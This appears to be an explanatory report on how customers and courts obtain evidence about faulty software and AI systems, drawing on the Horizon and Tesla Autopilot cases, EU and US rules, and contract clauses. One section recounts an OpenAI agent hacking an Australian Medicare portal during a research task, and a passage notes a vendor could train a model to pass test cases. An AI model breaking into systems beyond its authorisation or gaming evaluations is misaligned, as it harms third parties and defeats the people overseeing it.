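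In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and wrote that it would probably have rejected one of the main conclusions based only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. For the November review, METR could read a private version of the newer report and other internal data, so it could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion was right as well as whether the published argument was good enough.

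Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence might help other developers. That doesn't obviously fit the categories in the October terms, unless the evidence concerned model architecture. If METR repeated the assessment under those terms, Anthropic might have to redact less, and METR could say publicly if it disagreed with the redactions.

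## Disputed records in court: Horizon and Tesla Autopilot

OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR to examine them from the inside, and both companies could remove material from what it published. A court can order a company to hand over records it would rather withhold. In England, 555 people who had run post office branches used such orders to overturn the official account of the Horizon accounting system. In Florida, lawyers for a crash victim's family recovered data that Tesla had said it didn't have.

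### Shortfalls at the Post Office

Fujitsu built Horizon for the Post Office. The Post Office required subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of its branches, to use it. The High Court's glossary, *Bates v Post Office Appendix 3* (2019), dates the original version to 2000–2010 and its online successor to 2010 onwards. Horizon was conventional software with no learned weights.

A branch had a shortfall when it held less cash than Horizon showed. The Post Office generally held the subpostmaster liable for the difference, but a bug could produce the same shortfall as a theft. In October 2015, a subpostmaster at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time she pressed Enter. It recorded four transfers totalling £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found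 112 such events at 88 branches, going back five years.

Many subpostmasters repaid money they had never taken. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025).

### What "robust" left out

The Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and therefore very unlikely to have caused a given shortfall. In its opening submissions for the 2019 trial, which are in the archive of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, it called robustness "the critical question" and repeatedly discussed the likelihood and extent of the bugs.

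This argument is weak because a system can be right nearly all the time and still be a common cause of the cases that reach a court. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 branches each submit 12 monthly accounts a year, and a bug creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Horizon would be right for 99.99% of accounts but would still produce 12 large false shortfalls a year. If theft and human error cause another 24 large shortfalls, the software causes a third of the total. A low error rate across all transactions is therefore weak evidence that a disputed one is correct. The same applies when a vendor reports that a fault affected 0.8% of requests and the operator is asking about a request that went wrong.

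### The presumption that computers work

English law once made a computer's record inadmissible under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

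A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues, a defendant is unlikely to be able to get the evidence needed to show a fault without access to the system. A subpostmaster could see the branch's own figures but not Fujitsu's error reports, so had no way to learn that other branches had the same bug.

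The prosecution also had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. In October 2010, the month a court convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of theft, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office met to discuss a bug that caused mismatches between branches' receipts and payments. According to the meeting's notes, wider knowledge of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were challenging Horizon. Nobody told Misra's lawyers, who had argued that Horizon was unreliable. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

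Civil defendants could also have to disprove Horizon's figures, even without a formal presumption. PLC Magazine notes that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and that no presumption replaced it. Yet when the Post Office sued Lee Castleton over a shortfall of about £26,000, the judge treated the accounts Castleton had signed as binding unless he could show they were wrong. Castleton had no lawyer at the trial and no expert to examine Horizon. He lost in 2007, and the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

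### The known-error log

The group action led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates gave the claimants' side access to Fujitsu's records. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) followed a trial about the software alone, in which each side had an IT expert. The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, relied heavily on two sets of Fujitsu records. The Known Error Log described faults that support staff had met and how to handle them, and PEAK tracked individual incidents from the first report to the fix.

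The Post Office resisted handing over the Known Error Log. It first questioned whether the log existed, then called it irrelevant, and then said it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. Once the claimants had the log, they could match a bug to dates and branches. Mr Justice Fraser's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years in which they affected branches. A complaint that had looked like one subpostmaster's excuse was often one of a series in Fujitsu's own files.

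The records also disproved the Post Office's claim, repeated for years, that nobody could change a branch's transactions from outside. That claim implied that the subpostmaster or the branch's staff had made every entry. Richard Roll, who worked on Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, testified that its staff had altered branch data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. A Fujitsu manager called this misleading in his first witness statement, then corrected himself after checking the documents. The notes of the 2010 meeting had listed changing a branch's figures remotely as one way to deal with the receipts bug, with the risk that it would raise questions about tampering.

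Fraser found that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls and had done so on numerous occasions. He called the original version "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), a Post Office document in the inquiry's archive, identifies the judge's view that the then-current version was "relatively robust" as the one positive finding, and otherwise concedes defeat "on virtually every point".

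Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) conclude in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case backed by careful factual and expert evidence. Although they were the claimants' barristers and had reason to think well of their own side's evidence, the judgment supports them on this, because the Post Office's witnesses had to correct important statements once the documents emerged.

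Fujitsu stored Horizon's audit data with a code that would reveal later changes, much as a hash chain does. But the code couldn't show that a subpostmaster had made a particular entry, or that Horizon had recorded £8,000 once rather than four times.

### Where reform stands

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. By September 2026, the government that had asked for them had left office, and the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

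Campaigners in the House of Lords tried to change the law faster. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 on 11 February, then withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at another solution. By 10 March, peers were discussing a government plan to use the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Parallel Parliament's record of that day quotes one peer's complaint that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix". The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, and the presumption that computer evidence is reliable appears to have survived.

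Ministers' main objection is that nearly every prosecution uses some computer evidence, and having to prove that each device worked could delay trials for fraud or rape. Kidron replies that such evidence is too pervasive to be allowed to "remain above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

The ministry also argues, in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that the Horizon convictions came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that changing the presumption wouldn't stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, because section 69 was easier to satisfy than it sounds. In 1992, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. Fujitsu engineers could have given similar assurances about Horizon, as some did after the repeal. But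 in every case, even where the defendant had no expert, section 69 would at least have made the Post Office put forward someone the defence could question about faults.

The ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and excluding evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages. An AI agent's log would be hard to classify because the model generates the words and the harness records them, and a dispute could depend on either step. The ministry would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result.

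Kidron asked the minister how someone harmed by a computer error would make their case "without having proper access to the system". Procedure rules could help if they obliged prosecutors to disclose error logs early, but a rule that only invited the defence to raise specific doubts would leave defendants in the same position as the subpostmasters.

Some records may no longer exist. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office had claimed to have no information about Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon. Campaigners relied on former users to learn how Capture worked. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

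### A crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

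Tesla said that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his eyes off the road and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also said that no car in 2019, or at the time of the trial, would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start.

Much of this was undisputed. McGee admitted looking away, but testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this trust and had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Both accounts could therefore be true, as at Amazon, where permissions were loose and an agent did the deleting.

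Tesla had successfully blamed driver error before. In the first fatal Autopilot crash to reach a jury, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's faculty blog. Benavides, by contrast, was a bystander who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom issued a 70-page opinion that let the plaintiffs' main defect claims go to the jury.

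### The data on the chip

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and sensor data from it to Tesla's servers, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have this data.

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that records where the file is stored. The contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them. An investigator can therefore copy the whole chip, including the areas marked as free, and search the copy for fragments and for log entries that mention the missing file. Investigators work from a copy because switching on the original could overwrite what is left.

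The plaintiffs still had access to the Autopilot computer from the wreck. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs had hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data in a copy of the computer's chip. Tesla then found the package on its own servers. It told the court it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data wasn't there, and its lawyers denied that it had hidden anything.

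Outsiders can't easily tell whether a search missed a file through carelessness or on purpose. But Tesla's servers had received the file, so at least part of Tesla's system held a record of it throughout. The discovery also shows why a second copy outside the vendor's control is useful, since Tesla's mistake would probably have gone uncorrected if the wreck had been scrapped.

### What the data could and couldn't show

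The recovered data included the car's camera images and its software's analysis of them. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the system had detected the parked SUV and a person beside it, but had neither braked nor alerted McGee to take over.

When the system detected them matters as much as whether it did, because a time-stamped detection can help to show whether the car could have stopped or slowed in time. At 62 mph a car covers about 28 metres a second. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7.8 metres per second squared, it needs about 49 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.8 seconds. If the system had recognised the SUV two seconds before reaching it and braked immediately, the car could have stopped in time. If it had done so only one second before, the car would still have hit the SUV at about 41 mph.

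The data couldn't show why the system didn't respond differently. Autopilot combines ordinary code with neural networks trained on driving footage. A record that the network labelled an object "pedestrian" doesn't show its confidence in that label, or what in its training raised or lowered that confidence. The record also doesn't distinguish the network's role from that of the code that acts on its output. Tesla's point about the accelerator suggests a simpler cause, since a programmed rule that lets the driver override braking would have the same effect however accurately the network identified objects.

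A replay could distinguish these. It would run the 2019 software twice on the recorded images and sensor readings, once with the signal from McGee's foot on the accelerator and once without it. If the software braked only in the second run, the override was a cause. If it braked in neither, something else was also preventing it from braking. This is an ablation like the ones for language models, and it would need Tesla's code and weights as well as the crash data.

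The Tesla jury could find the design and warnings defective, as the plaintiffs argued, without knowing what happened inside the network. An operator suing a vendor may likewise be able to win without a full technical diagnosis if its contract promises a result.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

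Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. According to Electrek, the company argued in its 71-page motion that the verdict was contrary to common sense, basic Florida tort law and the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised nothing new.

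Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups warned that the verdict could stifle innovative products. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla and asked the court to at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. If the court applied that cap to Tesla's share of the compensatory award, the total would fall to about $170 million.

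The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's position that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision. The appeal was still pending then, so the verdict may change.

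### Time, money and the burden of proof

| | Horizon | Benavides v Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the records | Fujitsu, with the Post Office controlling most access | Tesla, but a copy survived on a chip from the car |
| What exposed the gaps | Disclosure of error logs, a former employee and expert analysis | Forensic recovery, then disclosure from Tesla's servers |
| Who had to prove what | Defendants had to cast doubt on the software; in the group action, claimants had to prove it was faulty | Plaintiffs had to prove a defect |
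| Time to a ruling | About 20 years from Horizon's introduction | Just over six years from the crash |

Only claimants with enough funding could reach this stage. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It settled with the 555 claimants for £57.75 million in December 2019, but lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took about £46 million. That left roughly £21,000 each, less than Castleton's original shortfall. None of the claimants could have paid for Coyne's work alone, and the evidence that helped one helped the others. In Florida, very large potential damages could justify paying experts for just two victims. The retailer with the refused refunds has no large group of fellow claimants and no claim worth millions, so it would struggle to fund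 either kind of case.

The burden of proof did the most harm in the Horizon cases, where the defendants also lacked the records. The plaintiffs in the Florida Tesla case bore this burden too, but they had the car's computer, and US courts can penalise a party that fails to produce evidence. The EU's new disclosure rules go further by easing the burden of proof for some claimants.

Horizon's errors took longer to correct partly because each case started from the presumption that the system worked. A conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, and the Post Office could cite it against the next defendant. The 2019 judgment overturned that presumption for Horizon, but most convictions stood until Parliament quashed them in May 2024.

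An operator using a hosted model is in some ways worse placed than the Florida plaintiffs because it never owns the machine that ran the model. If the vendor searches for records and finds none, the operator has no chip to copy. Its own transcripts are the closest substitute. For any other records, it depends on what the vendor has kept and what a court or contract can make the vendor produce.

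## What law and contracts let an operator demand

An organisation cannot ask for the records of a fault it does not know about. In 2026, Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, went twelve weeks without knowing that an OpenAI agent had broken into its statistics portal.

### Twelve weeks without notice

On 18 June, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending. It hacked the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

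Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

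The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened with an apology at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

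The wait made OpenAI's account harder to check. Services Australia reviewed its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. An agency that keeps logs for 60 days could still have done this on 12 August, 55 days after the breach, but by 10 September it would have deleted the logs it needed. On 18 September, while staff were still reviewing the logs, a ministerial briefing said there was no evidence of access to patient records, in words close to those of OpenAI's email.

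A contract would have been little help to Services Australia, because it was the agent's target, not a customer. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations even before it fully understands an incident, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. Such notification is still voluntary, but the Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

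### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains duties to keep logs, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. Those most useful to an operator apply to "high-risk" systems, though developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must also report serious incidents, to the European Commission's AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules. National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

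Most products in these disputes, such as coding agents, general chatbots and the retailer's refund assistant, normally fall outside the high-risk rules. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendments moved machinery to a similar sectoral approach. A hospital's sepsis model could qualify as high-risk through the medical-device rules.

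Suppose an employer uses a vendor's hosted system to rank job applicants, and in March it starts to put older women at the bottom. Four parts of the Act would matter:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime.
- Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the employer each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
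- Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
- Article 73 requires the vendor to report a serious incident to the national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of it, and to investigate.

Six months is long enough to cover most of the disputes described so far, but the logs may not contain the right fields. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* says the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and oversee its operation. It lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, which must record the times of use, the database searched, the matching input and the people who checked the result. It doesn't expressly require the employer's system to log the model version or the full input.

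Even a log with all of those might not show the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as confusion over who was supposed to check a result. If a recruiter had stopped reading the lower half of the list, the vendor's log of inputs and outputs might look normal.

The employer may be unable to read the log, because with a hosted system much of it is on the vendor's servers. The Act lets authorities request logs from the vendor, but gives customers no general right to a copy of the logs the vendor holds. It does require the vendor's instructions to explain, where relevant, how customers can collect and interpret logs.

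The vendor's incident report also goes to the authority, and Article 73 gives the employer no right to see the findings. The Article covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include discrimination in hiring. An employer that identifies such an incident must tell the vendor immediately.

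Article 73 requires the vendor to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule would be useful in almost any dispute. A quick rollback can protect users but destroy the conditions an investigator needs to reproduce the fault, so the vendor has to report first or preserve a copy.

According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement applies to the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their main requirements. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But without the postponed definition, it is hard to say which systems those duties cover, so they probably have little effect before the postponed dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that vendors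 must still have a monitoring plan, and that the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template.

An operator has a stronger claim to information if it turns a vendor's general system into a high-risk one, for example by building a recruitment tool on it. The operator then takes on the vendor's legal duties, and the vendor must help by providing information and technical access. Steptoe notes that the vendor does not have to help if it expressly prohibited the high-risk use.

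### Reports to American states

US state laws focus on catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, generally gives developers 72 hours to report.

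A disputed regression wouldn't normally count under either law. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, along with models that deceive their developers to escape controls. The Medicare breach probably fell outside it too, since nobody was hurt. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised summaries, so a customer couldn't use them to check what a vendor said.

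Illinois will require independent audits starting in 2028. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without looking at any particular customer's complaint, so even a published audit might not explain why an assistant began to refuse refunds. An American operator would still need its contract or a lawsuit to get that explanation.

### A defective product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives some injured people a much better way to get evidence. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, keeps their principle that a claimant need not prove carelessness, and names software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December,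 and a correction in May 2026 changed it.)

Suppose a family has an AI system that controls its heating. The vendor updates the system in January 2027, and two nights later it turns the heating off during a hard frost. A pipe bursts and causes €8,000 of damage. A court case would go roughly like this:

1. The family shows the court its temperature records and the date of the update. This only has to make the claim plausible.
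2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as version records and the tests it ran before the update.
3. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the vendor does comply but nobody can work out why the model turned the heating off, the court can still presume a defect, a causal link or both. The family must face excessive difficulty in proving the point and show that it is likely.
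5. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

This reverses the position of the subpostmasters, who had to cast doubt on a computer that the courts presumed to be reliable. It also makes the exact diagnosis less important. If the vendor replayed the night's data and showed that the old version would also have turned off the heating, that would prove the update wasn't the cause. But the product might already have been unsafe before the update. Evidence that the family had disabled the frost protection would help the vendor more, because a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

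The vendor can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update within the vendor's control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. But it can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Vendors of language models may use this defence often, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. The defence should be weaker if a simple test, such as running the system on a cold night, would have exposed the fault.

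### Why a business usually can't use it

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that isn't used professionally. If the same update burst a pipe in a company's café next door, the company would have no claim under these rules. A self-employed café owner could claim as a natural person, but not for property used exclusively for business.

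The directive also defines a defect as a lack of safety. Wrongly refused refunds lose the retailer money and goodwill but make no one unsafe, so they would not count as a defect even if the claimant were a person.

A business is more likely to be a defendant under the directive than a claimant. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it wasn't at fault, though not for money the agent loses. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves its agent's losses with the client. If the heating company had built its product on another firm's model, the family could sue the heating company, which couldn't use its contract terms to exclude liability to them. The company might then try to recover the money from the model's vendor, but a liability cap in its contract with the vendor could limit how much it got back.

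The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have done more for business operators. It would have covered fault-based claims outside contract by companies as well as individuals, and let courts order disclosure for high-risk systems. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, leaving such claims to national law. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

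Each member state also has to put the product directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 states under way and 13 reporting no significant progress. It does not list Germany as finished, although Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

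In a country that misses the deadline, a family generally can't enforce the directive against a private vendor. The family's lawyers would have to persuade the court to interpret the old law in line with the new rules as far as possible. The national laws implementing the directive will also differ. Under the directive, a claimant must face "excessive" difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link before a court presumes it, but Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive".

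The UK has not yet changed its law. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform in England and Wales, has proposed treating software and AI as products. The Legal 500 expects the Commission's final report in late 2027.

### The trade-secret objection

A vendor that refuses to hand over evidence will usually say that it contains trade secrets. Under the directive, a court can still order disclosure, but it must weigh the protection of those secrets, limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and take steps to keep the secrets confidential.

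A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes Germany's way of doing this. A court can appoint an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, in a separate proceeding. At first, the other side sees the material only through its lawyers. The court then decides how much of the expert's opinion to admit into the main case. This protects the vendor, but it may also exclude the people best able to spot a mistake. The retailer's lawyers, unlike its engineers, probably don't know how the assistant behaved before Tuesday.

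The German law also lets courts order disclosure from third parties. If the family sued only the heating company, the court could ask the model's vendor for its records. But a third party may refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if it refuses. So the vendor, which best understands the model, could have more freedom to withhold information than the heating company that sold it to the family.

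These procedures are for product liability claims, so a German retailer suing its vendor for breach of contract couldn't rely on the new disclosure rule. A&O Shearman notes that German civil courts otherwise have only specific, limited disclosure rules.

The trade-secret objection is much stronger for weights, training data and details of model architecture, which could help a competitor, than for records of which version answered a particular request or when a default setting changed, which would hardly help one. An operator should therefore ask for the version and change records separately, since a broad request for "all records relating to the model" makes it easy for the vendor to refuse everything.

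### What standard contracts offer

Most business operators get their rights mainly from the contract, and standard terms include few of the rights needed to contest an explanation. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms limited most liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000, even if the refused refunds cost it $60,000. Business contracts also commonly exclude lost profits, so the retailer might recover nothing for customers who left.

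Vendors offer some stability through dated model versions, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Neither would have alerted customers to the routing fault of 2025 or the caching bug of 2026, because the models kept their names and stayed in service. Many vendors also give customers a security audit report, but it covers things like access controls, not whether the model's answers have got worse.

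Both companies' terms prohibited reverse engineering. Rerunning fifty old refund requests should be safe, because the retailer is using the product in the ordinary way. Trying to extract a hidden system prompt or identify the model from its output is more likely to count as reverse engineering. A customer that wants to run such tests should get written permission before a dispute begins, because the vendor then has less reason to refuse.

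### Clauses for a disputed regression

The clauses below are in plain words, and a lawyer would need to adapt them. The periods and percentages are only suggestions.

| Clause | How it would have helped |
|---|---|
| The vendor will serve the dated version named in the order for 12 months, with the same weights and default settings. | The retailer could have held the vendor to one model, whatever happened to the alias |
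| The vendor will give 14 days' notice before changing a default, a system prompt or the way it handles reasoning, and will report emergency changes within two working days. | Claude Code customers would have had written notice of the lower default effort in March 2026 |
| When the customer reports a suspected fault, the vendor will keep its records of the listed requests for a year. | The records would have outlasted a 30-day deletion period |
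| Within ten working days, the vendor will state which version, settings and group of servers handled each listed request, and what it changed in the previous 30 days. | In 2025, customers could have learned which Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers |
| For 60 days after a disputed change, the customer may use the earlier version at the usual price. | The customer could run the old and new versions on the same cases |
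| The customer may test the service on its own cases, keep the results, and show them to an expert or a court. | The vendor couldn't call an ordinary comparison reverse engineering |
| If the parties still disagree, an expert they have already chosen may examine the raw reasoning, change log and test results in confidence, and will give both sides written conclusions. | Someone outside Anthropic could have checked why Claude produced no reasoning on some turns |
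| If the pass rate on agreed cases falls by 7 points or more, and a repeat test confirms it, the customer gets a 25% credit and may leave, unless the vendor shows that the customer caused the fall. | The customer would get a remedy without having to find the cause |

The fourth clause would probably be the most useful for the effort involved. It requires the vendor to provide facts it should already have, and a wrong answer would be a specific false statement that the customer could later disprove. It works only if the records have been preserved under the third clause and the customer has kept its request identifiers.

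The expert clause is adapted from the German procedure. Anthropic already gives METR much wider access, which weakens the objection vendors may raise that no outsider can see such material. The customer could also agree that the expert will disclose only the conclusions and the tests that support them.

The last clause is the hardest to write because it needs a threshold that chance alone will rarely cross. Suppose the normal pass rate is 80% and each test compares 290 earlier runs with 290 later ones. A measured fall of 7 points or more would appear in fewer than 2% of tests if nothing had changed, and in about 80% if the true rate had fallen by 10 points. A 10-point trigger would miss about half of those true falls. Requiring a repeat test to confirm a fall of at least 7 points makes false alarms much rarer, but reduces the chance of catching a true 10-point fall to roughly two in three.

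A vendor that knew the test cases could also train its model to pass them. To prevent this, the customer can give the vendor a hash of the cases when they sign the contract and reveal the cases only if there is a dispute. The vendor would still receive the test requests, but they would be hard to pick out from the customer's ordinary traffic.

A retailer that spends $2,000 a month is unlikely to get most of these terms. A hospital group or government department might, as might a reseller or trade association that negotiates for many small customers. The retailer can still choose a vendor that offers dated versions and returns a request identifier with every answer. It can also ask the support desk, in writing, which version handled its requests on a given day.
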